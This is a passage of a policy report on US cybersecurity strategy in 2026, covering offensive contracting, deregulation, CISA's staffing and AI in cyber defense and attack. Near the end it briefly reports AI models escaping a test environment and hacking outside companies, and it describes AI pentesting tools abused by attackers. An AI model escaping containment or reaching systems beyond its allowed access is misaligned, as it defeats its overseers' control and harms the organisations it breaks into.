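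The United States has dealt harshly with other countries' contract hackers. In the same November list, as reproduced by Tulsa Today, the White House takes credit both for charging 12 Chinese contract hackers and law enforcement officers and for having "unleashed vetted American companies". American officials would answer that the Chinese hackers attacked government agencies and dissidents, while the American companies will pursue thieves. The difference is real, but other governments may care less about it if the hacking takes place on their territory.

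Another objection concerns money and favoritism. A participating company can sell its services to private clients, receive information about the hackers who attacked them, and then propose that the government pay it to go after those hackers. CyberScoop reported that Jason Kikta, a former Cyber Command official, called the memorandum "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats". A company has little reason to conclude that a threat is minor or that the police in another country could handle it. Hackers who attack a bank with an expensive contract may also get more attention than those who attack a rural clinic, because the memorandum contains no public rule for deciding which gangs to pursue first.

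Cairncross defended the program in September, arguing that all Americans would benefit if businesses helped the government deter cybercrime (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). His point about the results is fair, since a company that disables the gang that attacked a bank also helps the gang's other victims. State and local agencies can also make agreements with the companies, which could help towns that own their water plants. His argument is less relevant to concerns about who selects the targets. Companies must disclose their client relationships to the coordination center, so officials could spot a conflict of interest, but nothing requires public disclosure.

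Britain has kept this work closer to the state. Its National Cyber Force, a government body created in 2020, disrupts criminals as well as hostile states. In 2023 the British government published the principles behind the force's operations and said it would rarely use such operations where another response would be more suitable. The American memorandum has no comparable instruction to try other methods first. Adding one would have little downside and would give officials a reason to reject proposals whose main attraction is the fee.

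Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, accepts the need to protect Americans from these crimes but wants Congress to provide the legal authority, procedures and money. Of the proposed remedies, a law would help the companies most. Congress could state that section 1030(f) covers contractors and limit their liability, neither of which a president can do alone. It could also require public reports, which the memorandum does not. But Congress could refuse to pass such a law, which may be one reason the administration did not ask for one.

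Wysopal, who does not want to take part himself, thinks even a well-run program would disappoint. "I don't think you can sort of offense your way to security," he told NPR. Evidence from earlier takedowns mostly supports his view, though it also suggests that a few well-chosen operations could help particular victims.

### Where the program stood in December 2026

The two directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures, and nobody can approve an operation that does not comply with them. By early December there was no public sign that they had finished. They may have finished without announcing it, since the memorandum does not require them to publish the procedures and parts of the procedures must follow a classified annex.

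Four days after the deadline, the administration was still moving to put leaders in place, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. Most firms would want both questions answered before signing a contract, so probably none had started work as of October.

The government has not named any company in the program. In August the White House did not answer when The Record asked whether any had agreed to join. In November it claimed to have "unleashed" vetted companies. This suggests they were already at work, though the claim may refer only to the memorandum. The list gives no example of a company, target or operation.

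The directors must send a first status report to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director by 8 February 2027, and another every year after that. Neither recipient has to publish the reports or send them to Congress. Cairncross, the program's most prominent defender, will have left office by then. The Homeland Security Council already helps to write the program's procedures, and the planned reorganization of the White House's cyber teams could give the council more influence over how the program runs.

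## Domestic defense: lighter regulation and a smaller cybersecurity agency

The administration is recruiting a few companies to hack foreign criminals and asking the rest to defend themselves under fewer federal rules. In the strategy's second pillar, the White House warns against reducing cyber defense to "a costly checklist". By March 2026 the administration had dropped two of the Biden administration's main requirements, and in July it suspended part of a third program. Meanwhile, CISA, which helps companies and towns defend themselves, lost about a third of its staff.

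### Telephone companies

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone carriers, responded to Salt Typhoon in January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office. It ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against intruders. The FCC based this ruling on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 wiretapping law that requires carriers to prevent anyone from intercepting calls on their premises without legal authority. It did not set detailed standards, but it said a carrier was unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. It also proposed requiring carriers to write a security plan and certify every year that they were following it.

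On 20 November 2025, a new Republican majority voted 2–1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. Brendan Carr, the chairman, argued that the ruling misread the 1994 law and did not tell carriers what they had to do. The commission relied instead on promises carriers had made in talks with it, including to patch equipment faster, review who had access, and look for intruders. Anna Gomez, the Democrat who voted against the repeal, objected that nobody could enforce these promises.

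Carr's legal argument was reasonable, since Congress wrote the 1994 law for wiretaps and a court might have rejected the wider reading. But the commission could have answered the complaint about vagueness by writing clearer duties. Instead, it dropped the proposal that might have led to them. The carriers promised measures similar to those in the ruling, with the main difference that a carrier that neglects them no longer breaks a federal rule.

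### Software for the government

In 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose network software many federal agencies used. Biden ordered stricter rules for the government's suppliers the following year. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producer had attested to following secure development practices. CISA issued the standard form in 2024. It covered practices such as protecting the computers used to build software, tracking code from outside suppliers, and checking for flaws before release. A senior employee had to sign it, and knowingly lying to the government is a crime, but nobody routinely checked the answers. In January 2025 Biden ordered suppliers to submit evidence that CISA could verify. Trump canceled that requirement five months later.

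On 23 January 2026, the budget office stopped requiring the form, calling the earlier process unproven and burdensome. Each agency now decides what assurances it needs from a supplier, based on its assessment of the risk. It may still use the form or ask for a list of a product's components, but it must keep an inventory of its software and hardware.

The old system was weak because it relied on companies' own assurances. The new one lets an agency ask harder questions about its most sensitive systems, but a supplier that sells to twenty agencies could now face a separate set of questions from each. Another contracting rule, first proposed in 2023, would instead standardize security requirements across agencies for unclassified federal systems. The administration expected to finish that rule in September, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026).

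### Defense contractors

Trump's first administration started the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification to check whether contractors protect sensitive information. Since November 2025, contractors have had to assess their own security. Many would also have had to pass an outside assessment from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon paused this second phase in July. Kirsten Davies, now Trump's choice for national cyber director, made the decision as the Pentagon's chief information officer. The Pentagon cited prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*).

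Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee in November that preparing for and passing an assessment would cost it just under $200,000. He did not want the Pentagon to lower its standards, and MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports his view that it should "aim the bar at the information that matters". He and other contractors complained that officials mark too much information as sensitive, or mark it inconsistently, so small firms have to protect whole sets of documents when only a few pages need it.

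Contractors still have to meet the underlying security standards, and the Justice Department can sue those that falsely claim they do. On 3 November it announced a $13 million settlement with two aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, over alleged security failures between 2018 and 2024. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not identify a specific cyberattack or data breach. Such cases make it risky to lie in a self-assessment, but they come years after the security failure. An outside assessor could find the failure before the contract begins.

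### Reporting attacks on critical infrastructure

The administration cannot drop the largest pending rule on its own, because Congress ordered it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires critical infrastructure companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA would use the reports to warn other likely victims and to identify attacks that belong to the same campaign. The requirement takes effect only once CISA has written a rule that defines who must report and which incidents count.

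CISA published a draft of its cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024. It missed the October 2025 legal deadline for a final version, then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, companies can report incidents to CISA voluntarily.

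The draft would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors. Businesses objected to this breadth and warned that the definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The warning about volume deserves attention because CISA has fewer people to read the reports than when it wrote the draft. But the draft leaves out most water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer. The town of Braham, Minnesota, where hackers stopped a pump in July, would probably not have had to report the attack.

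### Duplicated reports and compliance time

The best argument for changing the rules is that they overlap. A 2023 report by the Department of Homeland Security, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. CISA's rule would add another. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) notes that it would cover 72,000 defense contractors and subcontractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon. A publicly traded contractor must also disclose an attack to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important enough to affect their decisions. The three duties have different triggers, require different information, and all fall in the week when the company's security staff are busiest.

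The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, told Congress that its members' security chiefs spend 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners, and that their teams spend as much as 70 percent. These figures come from a lobby group's survey, and banks would need to do some of this work even without rules, such as keeping track of who can get into their systems. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found the same kind of problem in 2020 when it compared the security requirements that four federal agencies impose on states that handle their data. Between 49 and 79 percent of the requirements set specific values that conflicted with another agency's.

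Merging overlapping rules is slow because each agency has its own legal mandate, and Congress would have to change many of them. A bipartisan Senate bill in 2024 would have set up a committee under the national cyber director to align the rules, but it did not pass. The Trump administration has not finished merging the rules across the board either. The most practical step so far is an exception in the pending reporting rule, which would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it has given similar information to another agency that has agreed to share it with CISA. The exception will help only where CISA can negotiate such agreements.

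Ferren credits the administration for any work it does to align rules but thinks it wants general deregulation. The repeals support his reading. Conflicting deadlines are a good reason to merge reporting duties, but not to withdraw the FCC ruling, which created the main federal duty on carriers to protect their networks.

### The 2015 law on sharing threat data

With mandatory reporting delayed, the government depends on companies to share information willingly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes this less risky for them. (Its initials are also CISA, but the law and the agency are separate.)

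A bank that discovers an internet address sending malware to its staff might worry that warning rival banks would break antitrust law, that customers would sue over personal details in the logs, that journalists could obtain anything it sent to the government, or that regulators would use the information against it. The 2015 law protects companies against these risks if they share the information for cybersecurity purposes and first remove personal details they know are unrelated to the threat. It also overrides conflicting state laws. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) argues that the law enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, in which companies and the FBI worked together and shared what they learned with 80 other countries.

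Congress gave the law a ten-year life, and since it ran out has renewed it only for short periods:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law expired, and a government shutdown began the next day |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After another lapse of a few days, Trump signed an extension to 30 September that also covered the gaps |
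| 2 September 2026 | Trump signed a stopgap funding bill that extended the law to 11 December |

Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the first lapse appeared to have only a limited effect on data sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, which it did. But a lawyer who has seen two lapses has good reason to hesitate before approving a multi-year sharing agreement.

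Most members of both parties support a long renewal. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has delayed one because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House included a renewal through 2035 in its version of the annual defense bill. In November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep it in the final text, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

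As of 5 December, Congress had passed neither the defense bill nor another stopgap. Two days earlier, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had begun the process for a single package that would fund the government and might include the defense bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). Democrats and Republicans were still arguing over whether the package should cut off money for the war with Iran, and that dispute could again suspend the law on sharing malware samples. If the defense bill fails, another short extension of the law is most likely, because recent stopgaps have also extended it. The White House is preparing for a stopgap that runs to 31 March 2027 (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). Paul will have lost his chairmanship by then, because Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

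The administration wants the law to continue. Officials have made clear that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the law's protections, according to a letter from industry groups that Federal News Network quotes.

### Why companies spend too little on security

Lighter regulation improves security only if companies put the money they save into better defenses. Ferren sees little evidence that they will, because others bear much of the cost of a breach, which economists call an externality.

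A company that processes payments for medical clinics, for example, might face a 10 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost it $1 million and the clinics $4 million. It could halve that chance by spending $100,000 a year, but this would reduce its own losses by an average of only $50,000 a year, so the spending looks like a waste of money to the company. The combined losses of the company and the clinics would fall by an average of $250,000 a year, so together they would be better off if the company spent the money. The clinics could demand stronger security in their contracts, but they cannot easily tell a secure supplier from one that only claims to be secure.

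Losses that spread beyond a cyberattack's direct victims can be very large. *Pirates without Borders* (2023), by Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva, studied NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. NotPetya wiped companies' computers, and the damage spread to their customers, bringing the total drop in profits to about four times the initial drop.

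A regulator could require companies to spend too much on cybersecurity as well as too little. In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and colleagues modeled how much more a company should spend once it counts the harm to others. Under their assumptions, the extra amount is never more than about 37 percent of others' expected loss, because each additional dollar of protection prevents less loss than the one before.

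The Pentagon's pause is an early test of what companies do when a rule goes away. Redspin, a company that carries out the outside assessments, surveyed contractors in the summer of 2026. About 78 percent already had the certificate or were still working toward it, although 20 percent had paused their spending on certification, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). At least three-quarters reported no change in their other security spending. So far there is little sign that contractors moved the savings into better defenses or that the pause led them to abandon security. But the survey came very soon after the pause, and Redspin has an interest in showing that demand for its certificates remains strong. Many large contractors also still expect the certificate from their suppliers.

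### What studies show about rules and outcomes

There is little research on whether security rules prevent breaches, and most of it concerns personal data, because laws require companies to disclose when they lose it. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, compared American states that adopted these laws at different times. It found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average. The effect was modest, but the laws did not require companies to adopt particular protections.

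Studies of hospitals give some support to the complaint about checklists. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, found that organizations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures than those that waited for one. The benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had prompted the investment. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), by Corey Angst, Emily Block and colleagues, found that buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. Some hospitals adopted the technology mainly for show, and it worked better in those that built it into their daily routines.

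A hospital may pass an inspection by installing a monitoring system that nobody watches, which is a good reason not to judge compliance by counting products and documents. This objection is weaker against rules that require a few measures known to work and have inspectors check that they are in place. The hackers who stopped American water pumps got in through default passwords and other basic weaknesses that an inspector could have found in an afternoon.

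The water sector is lightly regulated, and many inspected systems have failed to meet even the basic requirements. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify that they have done so. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of that law. The agency had tried in 2023 to make states check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems, but it gave up after three states and two industry groups sued. Small towns would need money and technical help to meet any new requirement, which is partly an argument for a well-staffed CISA.

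### Britain's opposite course

Britain faces many of the same hackers and has chosen more regulation. Under its Telecommunications (Security) Act of 2021, carriers have a legal duty to find and reduce security risks, and a government code sets out specific measures and dates for completing them. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a carrier up to 10 percent of its relevant turnover. The British rules are much stricter than the ruling the FCC withdrew.

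In November 2025, the same month as the FCC's repeal, the British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend 2018 rules on energy, transport, water, health and digital services. The bill adds data centers and roughly 1,000 companies that run computer systems for other organizations. It also lets regulators single out suppliers whose failure would disrupt essential services. Companies must give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. The most serious violations carry fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

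British ministers justify this with the argument about externalities. The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its production for weeks and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that grades such events. It affected more than 5,000 organizations, many of them suppliers. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company pay its suppliers. But the new bill would not have applied to Jaguar Land Rover, because it does not cover car manufacturers.

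It is too early to say that Britain's approach works better. In 2025, four years after the telecommunications act, British officials reported that they had seen activity linked to Salt Typhoon in the country. The most encouraging British figure is for Cyber Essentials, a certificate based on five basic protections and required for some government contracts. According to the government, certified organizations make 92 percent fewer insurance claims for cyberattacks. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so certification doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the basic measures cost far less than $200,000, and the figure suggests that a checklist can be useful if it contains the right things.

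### CISA's losses and its search for a director

Critics object that the White House promotes offense while weakening the agencies responsible for defense. CISA is the main example. About 1,000 people left the agency in the first months of Trump's second term, including almost all of its senior officials, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Around 600 took a buyout. Others were laid off or retired early, and the Department of Homeland Security reportedly moved some staff to immigration enforcement. CISA also largely stopped supporting state and local election officials. In September 2025 it ended its funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The center had given state and local governments free warnings and monitoring, but it now charges for membership.

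Politics played a part in the cuts. Trump has resented CISA since it contradicted his claims that the 2020 election was rigged, and his officials accuse it of censorship over its work on misinformation. But the cuts went far beyond that work. In August 2026, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked the GAO to study the cuts, arguing that Congress did not know enough about them (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*).

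The agency has also gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed director. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after months without a vote. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February and has support from both parties. Even Bennie Thompson, who harshly criticized the strategy, credits him with bringing stability "following a year of chaos and incompetent leadership", according to CyberScoop's *Could Nick Andersen’s leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* The law limits how long an acting director can serve, and he has less standing than a confirmed one to defend the agency's budget.

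In November Trump passed over Andersen and nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir. At his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio denied that the events of 6 January 2021 were an attack on the Capitol. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Republicans have only a few weeks left in control of the Senate, and a hold would force its leaders to spend some of that time on the vote, though it would not defeat the nominee.

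### Rehiring

The administration began to change course in mid-2026. In June Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said CISA needed about 600 more people. The agency started with a plan to fill 329 "mission-critical" jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*. Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances by September. On 25 November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected more than 400 others in the coming months, and was exempt from hiring limits.

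This hiring does not replace all the staff CISA has lost. At LoSapio's hearing, senators heard that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. After the next 400 hires, CISA would still be short about 600 people if that figure already includes the 200 recruits, or about 400 if it does not. New employees also need time to learn how a water plant works or to gain the trust of the people who run it. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, has warned that former staff may not want to return after officials publicly criticized the agency and pushed people out.

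### Diplomats and the White House cyber office

The State Department created its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in 2022 to unify its work on cyber diplomacy. The administration has since dismantled the bureau. According to Ferren, the department scattered the bureau's offices, fired nearly a dozen staff, and left the post of cyber ambassador empty. CISA also cut its international offices.

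This weakens offense as well as defense, because American operations often involve servers in friendly countries. The United States also has to negotiate with allies over the share of the cost that the White House wants them to bear. Other parts of the department can take over some of this work, but foreign governments no longer have one obvious office to contact.

In June, Nextgov/FCW reported a serious decline in morale at ONCD. Its unnamed sources linked this partly to doubts in government and industry about how the office had handled AI security. The office's policy chief and one of the chief's deputies had just left, and ONCD borrowed a replacement from CISA, which left a gap there. Sean Cairncross's departure in November and the plan to absorb the office into a new White House structure have prolonged the uncertainty.

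### The administration's reply and the budget

The administration argues that it has refocused CISA on its core responsibilities of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. LoSapio told the senators that more money does not necessarily mean more security, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. He promised to look for gaps and ask for more if the agency needed it. The White House also points to work outside CISA, saying that nearly 500 engineers from private companies have joined federal agencies in less than a year through a program called US Tech Force. A CISA program, CI Fortify, helps infrastructure operators keep essential services running during a major disruption. Agencies must now fix the most dangerous flaws in their systems within three days.

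This response is partly reasonable. A smaller agency with the right specialists could protect federal networks better than a larger one without them, and the three-day deadline is an improvement if agencies meet it. The deadline is also mandatory, so the administration evidently considers binding rules useful when the government's own systems are at risk.

The budget is harder to reconcile with the claim about core responsibilities. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed eliminating 1,083 of CISA's 3,732 positions, which would have left 2,649. For fiscal 2027, it has asked to cut $385 million and about 867 positions, affecting critical infrastructure protection as well as election security and training. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said the proposal would eliminate the program CISA used to brief Michigan and other states about the threat to water systems in July. LoSapio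 did not commit to keeping the program.

The administration is hiring hundreds of people while asking Congress to abolish hundreds of jobs. Both could make sense if the abolished jobs are vacant or in different offices from the new ones, but MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) notes that the White House has not said how the hiring will affect CISA's overall size. The staff most at risk of losing their jobs under such a plan are those who work with states, towns and utilities. Companies with large security departments can manage without them more easily than a town of 1,700 people can.

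The objection was plainly right about 2025, when CISA lost a third of its staff and Congress provided $1 billion for offensive operations. It is less clearly right about late 2026, since the hiring shows that the administration accepts it cut too far. Congress has not adopted the 2027 proposal. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that none of the twelve annual spending bills had become law by 30 November. If the next stopgap funding bill runs to the end of March, the incoming Democratic majorities will help decide how many people CISA can afford to keep.

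## AI agents: the pledge to use them for defense and disruption

The US government is short of trained people, which gives it a reason to hand some of their work to software. In the strategy, the White House promises AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive" attackers, agentic AI for "network defense and disruption", and protection for the data, models and data centers behind American AI. Writing for RUSI, Pia Hüsch criticized the plan for relying on tools from loosely regulated technology companies to fix networks that such companies had built.

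### What the pledges would mean in practice

Defenders detect intruders by noticing when an account or device behaves in a way it never has before. They can divert intruders into an isolated copy of a system and deceive them by planting false information, such as a password that works only on a decoy.

Disruption happens on someone else's network. An agent that searched for a ransomware gang's servers, found a way in, and disabled them would be carrying out an offensive cyber operation.

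Protecting AI itself is a separate task. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and a thief who copies it gets the product without paying for the training. A competitor can also imitate a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. In September, US security agencies accused Chinese companies of attempting this, according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a memorandum of 5 June in which Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI.

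Suppose a criminal buys the stolen password of an employee at a federal benefits agency and gives it to an AI agent. At 2 am the agent logs in and starts opening forty files a minute. A detection tool raises an alert because the employee has never worked at night and no person opens files that fast. A defensive agent then collects what an analyst would want to know, including where the connection comes from and which other systems the account has reached. An analyst might need an hour to do this, which could be too long. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after first infecting a system.

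At 2:03 the intruder finds and tries an administrator's password that the defenders planted in a file. No employee has a reason to use this password, so the attempt almost certainly means there has been a break-in. It leads the intruder to a decoy server full of invented records. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends such traps partly because they use up an attacking agent's time and its limited number of attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

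The defensive agent now suspends the employee's account automatically. The agency approved this in advance because a mistake would only mean that one person had to call the help desk. Disconnecting the server that pays benefits is riskier, since a false alarm would stop payments to thousands of people, so the agent wakes the officer on duty, who reads its summary and decides. People still have to find out how the password leaked, check whether the intruder left another way in, and restore anything he changed.

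### Mythos and the June order

ONCD was already drafting an AI security framework in February 2026, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). The work became urgent in April because Mythos Preview, a model made by the American company Anthropic, had advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that Cairncross was leading the response after a year of cuts at CISA, the agency best placed to carry it out.

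Ferren writes in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the White House saw a "window of opportunity" for American companies and agencies to use the new models to fix as many software flaws as possible before adversaries had equally good models. AI companies gave selected defenders limited access to the models and sometimes paid for it.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on this in late May but called off the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30 days, according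 to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify for this early access. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a major developer could decline, that the review might be too short to find the risks, and that the government would gather sensitive details about models in one place, where spies could look for them. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that by August the White House had also excluded from the testing open-weight models, which anyone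 can download and run and which developers control least after release.

The cooperative approach broke down within two weeks. In mid-June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that another company had apparently warned officials of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. It also says the ban came before the order's classified testing could have begun.

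The administration relaxed the ban weeks later. Officials had a plausible security concern, but the ban took the models away from the defenders they had wanted to equip. Ferren adds that the ban damaged trust abroad, and that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly cited it to other leaders as a reason not to depend on American models.

### Gold Eagle and federal networks

The order's most visible product is Gold Eagle, the Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration announced in July. AI models now produce so many reports of possible flaws that several teams can waste time on the same one. Gold Eagle's staff are supposed to check that a reported flaw is real, discard duplicates, rank the rest by danger, and help get them fixed. A senior official said Mythos would join the search, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse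 for cyber vulnerabilities*. CISA and the Treasury released the screening software in August. It passes valid reports to CISA's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises about the Gold Eagle clearinghouse overblown, but thought it could help organizations decide what to fix first. Companies also have to trust the clearinghouse. A list of unfixed flaws in important software would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and in July the administrators were still building a way to share such information without leaks. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) praised Gold Eagle's "speed and scale" but did not say how many flaws the clearinghouse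 had helped fix.

Progress on federal networks is harder to follow. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives for civilian agencies, expand programs that provide AI-enabled defenses, and help hospitals, community banks and utilities get similar tools. He provided no new money. CISA has issued a directive on fixing the riskiest flaws first, but there is no public count of the agencies that use AI defenses or of the attacks those defenses have stopped. The clearest public sign of progress on disruption is Cyber Command's larger budget request for AI.

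### Was ONCD in charge?

Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, argues that Cairncross's office was not leading the government's response to Mythos, although Congress had created the office for this kind of problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly pushed for the executive order because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Some officials and industry figures also doubted that Cairncross, who had no technical background, could lead on such a complex subject.

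The office's design is part of the problem. The director has wide responsibilities but few powers of his own, so his influence depends on access to the president. Neither Cairncross nor Bessent knew in advance that Trump would postpone the May signing, so a more technical director might not have done much better. Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, as it gave the US trade representative responsibility for trade.

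In August, Cairncross defended the voluntary approach by saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government had finished writing it, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). That is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but it is less persuasive against a simple duty to let the government test a dangerous model before release, because such a duty would not go out of date so quickly.

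### The "super intelligence" order and accord

The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is about terminology. Trump tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

In the accord that Trump and six AI companies signed the same day, the companies promised internal controls to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check those controls, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. The one-page accord is voluntary and leaves open whether to turn the promises into law "over time". On 4 October Trump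 also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has until about the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The promise about hacking addresses something AI models had already done. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident in which one of its models had broken into other organizations' systems.

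### Attackers adopt AI agents

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weak points. In 2026, developers released free tools that let AI agents do much of this work, and criminals and spies began using them to attack systems without permission.

The FBI warned about one of these tools, ARTEX, on 13 November. Attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Most of the attackers' copies ran on Chinese AI models, which were cheap and had few visible safeguards. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October because of the abuse, but copies are still circulating.

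The attackers ranged from thieves to spies. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) describes several cases:

- An attacker stole personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean banks.
- South Korean police arrested seven people over separate attacks on more than 90 organizations, which yielded about 8.2 million records.
- A group aligned with China used a compromised backup service to try to enter the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 break-ins, about 7 percent.
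- Another Chinese espionage group targeted more than 200 organizations in 14 countries and got into at least nine, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

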